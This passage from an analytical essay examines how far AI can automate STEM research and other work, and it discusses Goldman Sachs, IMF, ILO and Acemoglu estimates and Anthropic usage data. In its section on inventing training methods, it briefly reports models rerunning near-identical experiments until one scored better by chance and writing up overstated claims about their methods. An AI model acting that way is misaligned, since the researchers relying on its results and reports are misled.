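If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about $280 each, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has risen more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

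The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The problems also had a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four problems, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the experts never had to work without the score.

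Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model search the literature to judge the originality of 540 of the models' solutions. None contained a truly new component, and the better ones mostly combined known methods. The experts' solutions also lacked truly new components; 20% were tuned versions of existing recipes, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. This result therefore doesn't distinguish the models from the experts, and forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent something.

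### Inventing methods and choosing problems

Models did less well in a test with a much larger budget. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 chip hours each to invent a method for training language models. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

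Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful their methods were. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Owen and Bye compared the models with a single human invention, which had worked well enough to be written up as a paper. Most human attempts to invent a training method also fail, so the models faced a higher standard than an ordinary researcher usually does. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same starting point and budget as the models.

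*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another test, in which agents work on questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors grade the agents' work. In two case studies the agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. This roughly matches the expectations of the AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D*, who considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

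Choosing which problem to work on is harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers have so far compared the choices of models with those of people:

- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They estimate that a human researcher would agree on 77%.
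- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with papers that researchers published in the same areas. The agents could find the general directions that a field was taking, but were worse at turning them into the specific approaches people pursued.
- Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, had eleven leading models sort pitches for management research into four levels of quality. They averaged 31%, where guessing would give 25%.

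All of these treat human opinion as the standard, so a model with better judgement than the field would lose marks for it. They are still evidence that models are weak here, since superior taste is unlikely to explain a score barely above chance. The weakness may not last, because models may be able to learn research taste from examples. Gong and colleagues also trained models on journals' past publication decisions, and these models judged the pitches better than both the leading models and human experts.

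### Medical diagnosis

Autor and colleagues listed medical diagnosis as nonroutine work in 2003, and doctors combine it with responsibility and personal contact. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in October 2026, describes a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

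The hard cases favour the system somewhat, because a general physician would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. The emergency cases weaken this objection. But a simulation provides every finding as clear text on request, while a real doctor has to notice that a patient is limping or leaving something out. The figures also compare the system alone with physicians alone, so they don't show whether a physician who uses the system adds anything to it. A prediction of augmentation depends on that.

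### Laboratory work and design

Language models have changed the physical side of STEM work least. A model can plan an experiment, but a technician still has to prepare the samples. Predictions about robots suggest that this physical work will take longer to automate. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Running an unfamiliar experiment in a crowded laboratory is much harder than folding laundry.

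Engineering design falls somewhere in between. A model can do the calculations for a bridge and draft its drawings, and engineers can check much of this with existing software. But they have to check at the site whether the ground is as firm as the survey suggests, and a mistake may not show for years. This resembles the augmentation that the Forum expected, although the reason is that checking is slow and expensive, not that the thinking is difficult.

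### Whether demand for STEM workers will grow

The official American projections for STEM jobs are optimistic. This table's figures for broad groups come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), and those for individual occupations come from a summary of the Bureau's data by the technology news site TechInformed.

| Occupation or group | Projected change in employment, 2025–35 |
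|---|---|
| Data scientists | +35% |
| Computer and information research scientists | nearly +22% |
| Life, physical and social science | +7.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | +7.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | +6.8% |
| Web developers | nearly +4% |
| All occupations | +3.5% |

The Bureau rates web developers' exposure to AI as very high but still expects their number to grow at about the average rate. It expects demand for AI systems to help increase the number of data scientists and computer research scientists.

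If AI makes each worker more productive, demand must grow a lot for these projections to hold. Suppose output per worker in computer and mathematical jobs rises by 50% over the decade. Employment can then grow by 7.3% only if the amount of work employers want done grows by 61%, because 1.5 × 1.073 is 1.61. Demand could grow that much, since cheaper software has often led people to want more of it, but we can't tell from the trials of programmers' speed whether it will.

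Growth in an occupation also doesn't protect the people already in it. *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray, 2020) explains why engineering and computer science graduates start with high pay but lose much of their lead. An earlier version of the paper estimated that their earnings advantage falls by more than half within ten years. Using online job advertisements, Deming and Noray found that the skills employers ask for change especially fast in technical jobs, so workers learn new skills with experience while their old ones lose value.

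In a simplified version of the idea, a graduate starts with 100 units of useful skill, then each year learns 10 more and loses a fixed share of the total as skills become outdated.

| Share of skills that becomes obsolete each year | Useful skill after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 173 |
| 8% | 114 |
| 12% | 88 |

At 8%, a worker with ten years' experience is only slightly more useful than a new graduate with 100 units, and at 12% the worker is less useful. If AI makes technical skills obsolete faster, older STEM workers could be worse off even while the number of jobs grows. AI might also help them learn faster, which would counteract this effect. New graduates used to benefit from knowing the latest tools, but language models may now provide that knowledge too. Employment of young software developers has already fallen, though economists disagree about why.

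Sahai expects a need for many more mathematicians, even if they aren't better than AI. He imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power plant based on principles no one had thought of. A theorem about the plant's safety would apply only to a mathematical model of it, so before building the plant, people would need to understand the model and the evidence that it fits reality. He argues that AI couldn't make a few mathematicians effective enough to do this work, because people can only understand difficult ideas at a human pace, however good their tools are.

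This is a good argument that societies should want more mathematicians, but it doesn't establish that anyone will pay for them. A company racing to build the plant may settle for the AI's own assurance unless a regulator demands more. The mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) states a similar assumption in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, where he argues that AI will create more jobs than there are people to fill them, provided that each industry commits to helping humanity flourish. Students have to decide whether to study mathematics without knowing whether industries will do this. Lozano-Robledo (2026), in *What should we tell our students?*, advises those who doubt their prospects in mathematics to keep studying it.

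The opposing view is that augmentation was a passing stage. Eloundou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models might first help people and later replace them, with jobs becoming less secure in between. Mathematical proof seems to have gone through this sequence within a few years, and programming is partway through it. Patel expects AI research to follow soon, because AI companies care much more about whether a method works than about whether anyone understands it. Trying thousands of plausible ideas is therefore more valuable there than in mathematics.

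The failures at inventing training methods are evidence against Patel's predicted timing, but not against the predicted direction. Patel also concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic abilities to learn and that this limits their productivity in real jobs. For example, a programmer who has worked on a company's code for two years remembers the reasons for its unusual parts, while a model with no memory of earlier tasks has to work them out again or be told.

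Even people who expect slower progress don't expect augmentation to last a whole career. According to Patel, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, when someone who graduates at 22 in 2027 will be 35. The Bureau's projections end in 2035, so STEM employment could grow as projected until then and still shrink soon afterwards.

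## The share of work automatable in advanced and emerging economies

The best-known figures for whole countries come from the bank Goldman Sachs. According to its *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, AI could ultimately automate around 25% of labour tasks in advanced economies and 10–20% of work in emerging ones. The bank's economists scored work in the United States and the euro area, then adjusted the result for the mix of jobs in other countries, though people often quote the shares as if somebody had examined the work in each country.

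### Thirteen activities

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, a Goldman Sachs report from March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues used O\*NET's broader work activities instead of its thousands of separate tasks. They reviewed research on likely uses of generative AI and judged that it could automate 13 of 39 activities, including getting information, analysing data, scheduling and keeping records.

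O\*NET also rates how demanding an activity is in each occupation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI could do work up to level 4.

| Activity | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Follow a standard blueprint | Review a budget | Study international tax laws |
| Scheduling | Book patients into a fixed timetable | Plan shifts for clerks in a large shop | Plan a conference with parallel sessions |
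| Monitoring | Check whether bread is baked | Test electrical circuits | Check a patient in critical care |

They then estimated how much of each occupation's workload AI could take over, weighting activities by importance and difficulty. In its simplest form, the calculation is

share automatable = Σ(importance × level) for exposed activities up to level 4 ÷ Σ(importance × level) for all main activities.

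Here are some invented ratings for the letting-agency assistant:

| Activity | Among the 13? | Importance | Level | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Yes | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Administrative work | Yes | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Recording information | Yes | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Dealing with the public | No | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Negotiating | No | 4 | 4 | 16 |

The exposed activities add up to 30 and all five to 66, so AI could do 45% of the job.

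Hatzius and colleagues also assumed that AI can't automate occupations that involve a lot of outdoor or physical work. Weighting the occupations by employment, they estimated that AI could automate 25% of work in the United States and 24% in the euro area. The American shares range from 46% in office and administrative support to 1% in cleaning and grounds maintenance, with legal work at 44% and construction at 6%.

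Some results in between are surprising. Computer and mathematical jobs are at 29%, below sales jobs at 31%, probably because O\*NET files programming under "working with computers", which isn't one of the 13 activities. Farming, fishing and forestry jobs are at 28%, despite the rule about outdoor work.

To separate automation from augmentation, the bank assumed that AI would probably replace workers in occupations where it could do at least half of the work, and assist those in occupations where it could do 10–49%. On that assumption, 7% of American workers would probably be replaced, 63% would be assisted and 30% would be unaffected. The letting assistant, at 45%, would be assisted. Hatzius and colleagues offered this split only as an illustration, but their productivity estimate depends on it.

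### What the difficulty cut-off does

If the assistant's rating for getting information rises from level 3 to level 4, the automatable share rises from 45% to 49%, because harder activities carry more weight. At level 5, the activity is above the cut-off for automation, and the share falls to 24%.

A strict cut-off can misclassify work because each rating is an average. An occupation might spend half of its information work looking up tax rates at level 3 and half studying foreign tax law at level 6. The average is 4.5, so the cut-off excludes all of this work, including the easy half. If another occupation does 60% of its information work at level 2 and 40% at level 6, the average is 3.6, and the cut-off counts the hard part as automatable too. These errors go in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

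The bank may have applied the cut-off less strictly than this. Its level 6 examples include ruling on a complicated motion in court, and much other legal work should also be above level 4. A share of 44% for legal occupations is hard to explain unless the bank gave partial credit for activities above that level.

The scale also measures how difficult a task is for people rather than for language models. A language model with no camera or oven probe can study international tax law, a level 6 task, but can't check whether bread is baked, a level 2 task. Current models can do much of the paperwork that the bank judged too difficult for AI in 2023.

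One would expect the bank's estimate to rise a lot as models improve, but its own scenarios suggest otherwise:

| Assumed ability of AI | Share of US work automatable | Added to annual productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Much weaker (level 2) | 14% | 0.3 points |
| Slightly weaker | 20% | 0.8 points |
| Baseline (level 4) | 25% | 1.5 points |
| Slightly stronger | 26% | 2.4 points |
| Much stronger (level 6) | 27% | 2.9 points |

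Raising the cut-off from level 4 to level 6 adds only two percentage points to the share of work that can be automated. Above level 4, the main limits are the list of 13 activities and the exclusion of physical jobs. If AI worked with robots and existing machinery to automate physical tasks, the share would be 35%.

The productivity gain in the last column is much more sensitive, rising from 1.5 to 2.4 points when the share of automatable work rises only from 25% to 26%. Presumably some large occupations are just below the 50% line, and a slightly stronger AI moves them from "assisted" to "replaced". If so, the bank's productivity forecast depends more on this threshold, which was chosen for illustration, than on how much work AI can do.

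The scenarios may also explain why the headline figure has hardly moved since. *Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the bank still put the American share at 25% in January 2026, and *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) repeats the figure in March. Both describe it as a share of work hours, although the 2023 method weighted activities by importance and difficulty, not by time. In June the bank raised its estimate of the share of workers displaced from 6–7% to over 9%, but according to *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (PYMNTS, 2026), it did so by changing how it counts job losses. In October it still assumed that AI would raise productivity by 15%, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

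### From the United States to the rest of the world

For other countries, Hatzius and colleagues adjusted the American and European results for each country's mix of industries. A simplified example with two invented countries shows how this works.

| Kind of work | Automatable | Workers in country A | Workers in country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Other services | 20% | 40% | 35% |
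| Farming and building | 5% | 15% | 50% |

For country A the sum is 0.45 × 40 + 0.40 × 20 + 0.15 × 5, or about 27%. For country B it is 0.15 × 40 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.50 × 5, or 15.5%. These results are close to the bank's figures for advanced and emerging economies. An office clerk is equally automatable in both countries, so the whole gap comes from B having a smaller share of clerks.

The bank made one exception to this rule, assuming that AI would have no effect on farming in emerging economies because farms there produce different things in different ways. In a country where 40% of people work on farms, applying the American rate of 28% would add 11 percentage points to the automatable share, nearly as much as the gap between A and B. The assumption is reasonable, since smallholders have little paperwork to automate. But offices that keep their records on paper also differ from American ones,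 and the bank made no allowance for that.

Even the figure for advanced economies is partly an extrapolation. The March report covers the United States and Europe, while *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Briggs, 2023) applies the same estimate, a quarter of work, to the United States and other developed markets.

The bank estimated that 18% of work worldwide could be automated, and that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs was exposed to automation. In this count, four jobs that are each a quarter automatable add up to one. The bank's 2026 article omits "equivalent" and describes 300 million jobs as "exposed to automation", which could be read as 300 million people.

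The two global figures are also hard to reconcile. If 300 million jobs are 18% of the total, the total is about 1.7 billion, roughly half the world's workers. The bank may have counted only the countries it covers, or counted part-time and informal jobs as fractions of full-time jobs.

Hatzius and colleagues estimated the effect on productivity by adding the labour that firms save, the higher output of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers who find new ones. They based the estimate for workers who keep their jobs on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, where productivity typically grew 2–3 percentage points a year faster. In total, they estimate that annual productivity growth in the United States would rise by about 1.5 percentage points over a decade, starting when around half of businesses use the technology. If the gains took 20 years, the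 yearly increase would be half as large.

Goldman Sachs expects similar gains in other advanced economies and 0.7–1.3 points a year in most emerging ones. The March report estimated that the global gain would raise world output by 7%. The later article mentions up to 15% in the long run, but the bank expects less in practice because ordinary forecasts already include some technological progress and underlying productivity growth has been slowing. The bank's October 2023 growth forecast was much more modest. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US Global Long Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023), it added 0.1 points to American growth in 2027 and 0.4 points in 2034, and 0.2 points by 2034 for the more advanced emerging economies.

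### What the IMF and the ILO found

The IMF and the ILO also find more exposure in richer countries, but they report the share of workers exposed rather than the share of work. The IMF figures here come from the 2024 study by Cazzaniga and colleagues.

| Estimate | Richest countries | Emerging economies | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs: work AI could automate | 25% | 10–20% | |
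| IMF: workers in high-exposure occupations | 60% | 40% | 26% |
| ILO, 2025: workers in occupations with some exposure | 34% | | 11% |
| ILO, 2023: workers in occupations open to automation | 5.5% | | 0.4% |
| ILO, 2023: workers in occupations open to augmentation | 13.4% | | 10.4% |

Someone whose job is 30% automatable adds 0.3 to the bank's count of jobs. The same person adds one to the IMF's count if their occupation is above the median for exposure, and zero otherwise. The IMF's 60% and the bank's 25% could therefore both be right. News reports often omit this distinction. MIT Sloan, for instance, summarises the IMF's global figure as AI affecting almost 40% of jobs.

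The ILO's 2023 study estimated that workers in high-income countries are about 14 times as likely as those in low-income countries to be in an occupation open to automation, but only about 1.3 times as likely to be in one open to augmentation. Nearly all the occupations it classed as automatable are clerical, and low-income countries have few clerks. Occupations open to augmentation, such as teaching and shopkeeping, involve a mixture of tasks and exist in countries at every income level.

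The IMF and the ILO, like Goldman Sachs, gave each occupation one score and applied it in every country, so a bookkeeper in Malawi gets the same score as one in Germany.

### Scoring the same task in 124 countries

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) drops this assumption. It uses a language model to rate 18,797 O\*NET tasks separately for each of 124 countries, about 2.3 million ratings in all. Each rating indicates whether current technology, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI, could take over a meaningful part of the task at acceptable quality and cost under that country's conditions.

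The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. It tends to rise with income, but China ranks above every richer country. These percentages aren't comparable with the bank's because every task on the American list counts equally, no matter how many people in the country do it.

The same task can count as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones. This is true of 43.2% of tasks in low-income countries and 6.7% in high-income countries. Local conditions also change which occupations are most exposed. The rank correlation between the local and American rankings of occupations by exposure is 0.95 in the median high-income country and 0.76 in the median low-income country.

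If this is right, the two-country example overstates the share of work that can be automated in country B. Suppose that missing records and equipment lower B's rates from 40% to 25% for office work and from 20% to 10% for other services. The share for the whole country then falls from 15.5% to just under 10%, even though people do the same jobs.

The language model that rated the countries may lack detailed knowledge of them, and could be turning general impressions, such as that South Sudan is poor, into thousands of precise-looking labels. Garg and colleagues therefore tested whether the country ratings help predict which technologies firms use, each time leaving out the country they wanted to predict. In a World Bank survey, the ratings did better than fixed industry scores in 11 of 12 countries and reduced the overall error by 12.6%. Adding them to other measures also improved predictions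 of firms' use of AI in 19 of 23 countries. These results are decent evidence that the ratings contain real information, at least on average. But the data on firms' AI use come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, so they provide little evidence about the poorest countries, where the ratings matter most.

The *Atlas* also reports the opposite of the ILO's findings on automation and augmentation. In every country, tasks where technology would mainly replace labour outnumber those where it would mainly help workers, and replacement makes up a larger share of exposed work in poorer countries. This is partly because ordinary rule-based software accounts for over half of exposed tasks in low-income countries, compared with about a quarter in high-income ones. AI is central to about 35% of exposed tasks in low-income countries and over 70% in high-income ones. But even among tasks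 where AI is central, replacement is more common than augmentation in low- and middle-income countries.

Different definitions also explain some of the disagreement. The ILO counts partly automatable occupations as augmentable, while Garg and colleagues exclude a task from the exposed group if technology would assist the worker without noticeably reducing the labour it takes. For example, they wouldn't count a chatbot that helps a nurse in a rural clinic check dosages, which might improve patients' treatment but take the same number of hours. The *Atlas* therefore probably understates augmentation in poor countries. About half of exposed tasks could be either automated or augmented, depending on how firms organise the work.

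### An American task list abroad

Even when tasks are rated country by country, the list of tasks still comes from O\*NET, which describes American jobs. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it can't capture all the differences in what people do elsewhere, especially in informal work. A market trader may have the same occupational code as an American shop assistant, but the assistant looks up stock on a computer, while the trader already knows what is on the table and which customers will pay next week. Applying the American list to the trader probably overstates exposure.

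Wages affect exposure even where the tasks are the same. Suppose a system for processing invoices costs $3,000 a year, including the time someone spends checking it, and saves 400 hours of clerical work. If clerks cost $25 an hour, the firm saves $10,000 in wages and the system pays for itself. At $3 an hour it saves only $1,200, so the firm keeps the clerks. The break-even wage is $7.50 an hour. A cheaper model would lower that wage, but the firm would still have to pay for checking the results and putting its invoices into digital form.

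Connectivity is the other obvious condition. Internet use and income per person are the two strongest predictors of a country's exposed share in the *Atlas*, though Garg and colleagues do not call them causes. They also analysed the model's explanations of its ratings. Machinery, structured records and digital systems appeared more often in the explanations for exposed tasks, while local knowledge and trust appeared more often in those for unexposed tasks. For example, software can check a land title if there is a digital registry, but not if the check depends on knowing whom to ask at the local office. The explanations come from the same model as the ratings, so they are ideas to test rather than separate evidence.

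Poor connections between systems should hold back automation more than augmentation, because asking a chatbot for advice takes only a phone, while automating a payment requires digital invoices, approvals and bank details. This is another reason to doubt that AI in poor countries will mainly replace workers, at least at first.

Outsourced services don't fit any of these methods well. A bookkeeper in Manila who works for a firm in Chicago earns a Philippine wage but uses the Chicago firm's digital records, so national averages for internet use or paper records don't describe this job well. The client also decides whether to automate the work, and can do it without anyone in the Philippines buying anything.

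Outsourcing also tends to separate routine work from the rest of a job. If the letting agency sends its translations and scanned forms to a contractor abroad, the assistant keeps the visits and the contractor's job consists almost entirely of exposed tasks. An American description of the occupation would understate the contractor's exposure. Countries with large call centre and back-office industries could therefore be more exposed than expected for their income, even if most of their other workers are less exposed. Low wages still give such jobs some protection, because the software has to cost less than the contractor, who charges less than an American clerk would.

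### From automatable to profitable

The invoice example applies within rich countries too, since technology that can do a task may cost more than it saves. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much this matters for the United States. The economist's paper, first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain for the whole economy depends on how large a part of it gets cheaper and by how much:

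productivity gain = share exposed × share of that profitable to automate × cost saving × labour share.

Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital together. The labour share is the part of the value of exposed work that pays for labour. With Acemoglu's inputs the calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066,

a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, which is the source of the often-quoted claim that AI will take over only about 5% of tasks within a decade. People also still quote a figure of 0.71%, which comes from the abstract of the April 2024 draft in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

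Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu differ little on how much work is exposed. Replacing Acemoglu's 20% with the bank's 25% raises his result only to 0.83%. His formula comes close to the bank's 15% only if firms automate all of the exposed work and it then costs nothing, which gives 13% (0.25 × 1 × 1 × 0.535). The comparison is rough because the bank forecasts output per worker, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment. Still, most of the gap comes from their assumptions about what happens after a task becomes technically automatable.

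Other economists have used similar formulas with different inputs. The numbers in this table come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which also lets readers try their own. Korinek and colleagues describe three scenarios for the six years to 2030. They measure cost savings as logarithms, so 0.30 means costs fall by about 26%.

| | Share exposed | Profitable share | Cost saving | Labour share | Productivity gain |
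|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are higher than Acemoglu's by factors of 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07. None of these differences looks absurd, but multiplied together they make the result ten times as large. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* puts the exposed share of labour income at 40%, and using that figure alone would double Acemoglu's result.

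Acemoglu's profitable share is probably too low for language models. It comes from research on computer vision, where a firm may have to install cameras and train a system for one job. A language model that already works for millions of users spreads its development cost much more widely.

The cost saving of 27% also looks out of date. It comes from early experiments in which people worked with an AI assistant but still did much of the task themselves. The saving can be far larger when an agent does the whole task. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a model's run cost about 3% as much as an expert's work. Few tasks allow so large a saving, and checking the results also costs money. But if the average saving were 90%, Acemoglu's formula would give 2.2% even with the other inputs unchanged.

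*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical reply, discusses the four ways Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, making people better at the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His formula covers only the first two. The omission matters more now that AI helps prove theorems and design experiments. For example, the formula would not count the gain from a better method for multiplying matrices, which makes existing computations more efficient without automating anyone's task.

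Acemoglu argued in the 2024 draft that even the small estimate might be too high, because early studies looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Later gains would have to come from harder tasks, where success depends on context and has no objective measure. The distinction has held up well, since models have advanced most where answers are easy to check. But many more tasks have proved easy to learn than the 2024 inputs allowed for.

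In July 2026 the economist Acemoglu still expected AI to replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years, according to a Chinese translation of his essay published by 虎嗅网, *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). The essay's best example is speech recognition. In 1997 the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised words with 95% accuracy, but consumers got little benefit for the next twenty years because of a company takeover, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. Because this argument is about adoption, better models only partly weaken it. However, Dragon is a single case, and a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser avoids some of the obstacles it faced.

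Acemoglu's calculation covers only the United States, but the distinction between work that can be automated and work that is profitable to automate should matter more where wages are lower. Suppose 27% of work is automatable in country A and 15.5% in country B, where labour is cheaper. If firms find 23% of that work worth automating in A but only 10% in B, they would automate about 6% of all work in A and 1.6% in B. A's share of automatable work is less than twice B's, but its share of profitable automation is about four times B's. If costs later fall so far that nearly all automatable work is worth automating in both countries, the shares would rise to nearly 27% and 15.5%, and low wages would have delayed automation in B without preventing it.

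## Checking the estimates against usage and tests

Exposure scores mostly reflect what raters think a model could do. Researchers can now check them against usage recorded in logs or reported by workers, and against tests in which experienced workers grade models' output. The evidence supports the scores' broad ranking, with models used much more in computing and analysis than in manual work. Clerical work is the hardest to interpret because most methods rate it as highly automatable, but fairly few clerical workers say they use AI.

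### Matching conversations to tasks

Chat logs usually don't include the user's job, so AI companies have a model match each conversation to the O\*NET task or activity it most resembles. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 to do this for August 2025 conversations from the chat product Claude.ai and from Anthropic's application programming interface (API), through which other software sends requests to Claude. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up 36% of the chats and 44% of the API traffic.

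Adding up chats by occupation is a poor way to find out which occupations use AI. If the invented letting-agency assistant asks Claude to make a letter about overdue rent more polite, the model classifying the chat may match it to an editing task that belongs to other occupations, because the text shows only that someone wants a letter edited. Bick and colleagues found this problem in data from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. More than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written materials or documents, but only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. The ten most common tasks account for 46–61% of use in the chat data, compared with 22% in a survey that asked workers directly.

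Employers' records can supply some of the missing job titles. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched messages with job titles at 1,764 organisations using ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. But some users had no usable job title, and American public companies that buy the product tend to be larger and spend more on research than those that don't.

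Counting messages is also different from counting users. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 80% of chief executives use generative AI at work, one of the highest shares of any occupation, but they may use it less often.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) found no queries for 15,229 of the 17,659 tasks in Anthropic's August 2025 usage data. Many of these tasks must be physical, but others may just be rare, or the model may have matched their queries to a more generic task.

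### Anthropic's five usage patterns

Anthropic also has a model label how the user works with Claude in each conversation. The examples here are invented.

| Pattern | Example | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | The assistant asks whether a letter to a tenant is clear | Augmentation |
| Learning | The assistant asks what a clause in a lease means | Augmentation |
| Task iteration | The assistant and Claude work out a repayment plan together | Augmentation |
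| Feedback loop | Claude writes a letter, and the assistant asks for a friendlier version | Automation |
| Directive | Claude translates a notice, and the assistant takes the result | Automation |

Task iteration is hard to distinguish from a feedback loop because both involve several rounds, but in task iteration the user contributes to the work rather than only reacting to it.

Appel and colleagues classified about 49% of chats and 77% of API traffic as automation. Steele and Cruz get about 40% and 70% from the same data release, possibly because they count queries without a classified pattern as augmentation. The result also depends on which model does the labelling. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August chats with the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45% instead of 49%.

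Directive use rose from 27% of chats in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025, too large a change to attribute to the labelling. People may have delegated more because the models improved, or because users had learned what they could safely delegate.

The newer data don't continue this trend. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that augmentation had risen slightly in chats by February, because of small increases in validation and learning. It also reported that automation had fallen sharply in API traffic. That fall is hard to interpret because coding was moving from the chat product to the API through Claude Code, a coding agent that splits a job into many small requests. Anthropic labels each request separately, so the measured share of automation could fall even while people hand over longer jobs.

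In the latest edition of the index, from June, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decides on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same tasks. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. When only conversations with Sonnet models were compared, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. How much people delegate thus seems to depend on the product as well as the model, so a share measured in one product may not hold for another.

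### Delegation in a chat and automation at work

A directive chat shows that a user handed Claude a task, but not who would have done it otherwise. If a café owner asks Claude to translate a menu, the chat counts as automation whether the owner would have paid a translator, done the translation themselves or left the menu untranslated. Conversely, if the owner spends 13 rounds improving an advertisement with Claude, the chat counts as augmentation even if a copywriter loses the commission.

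API traffic is probably closer to automation at work, because companies build the models into their own systems. But those systems can also support a person. For example, a call centre's software might request a suggested reply to each customer and show it to an agent, who decides whether to send it. The request would look directive in the log, although the agent is still doing the task.

When a model completes a task alone, it can also leave a person with the new task of supervising it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produce would take even non-technical employees half their working week, so employees build tools to monitor the agents instead. Few employers use AI as heavily as Anthropic does.

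People who delegate a lot of work to AI don't seem to feel that it is replacing them. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 regular Claude users to their usage, and those with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. This could be because people who are enthusiastic about AI delegate more to it. The survey would also tend to miss people who had lost work to AI and stopped using Claude.

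A company can also automate work by reorganising it, which no single conversation would reveal. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. The five patterns describe how a user and a model divide the work within a conversation, so finding out how an employer divides up a job requires studying the job itself.

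### Turning usage into scores for occupations

Massenkoff and McCrory, two economists at Anthropic, built a measure of "observed exposure" from the company's logs of work-related use. As Steele and Cruz describe it, a task scores 0 if it appears in fewer than about 100 queries, or if the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues gives it no exposure. Any other task scores

0.5 + 0.5 × share of its use that is automated.

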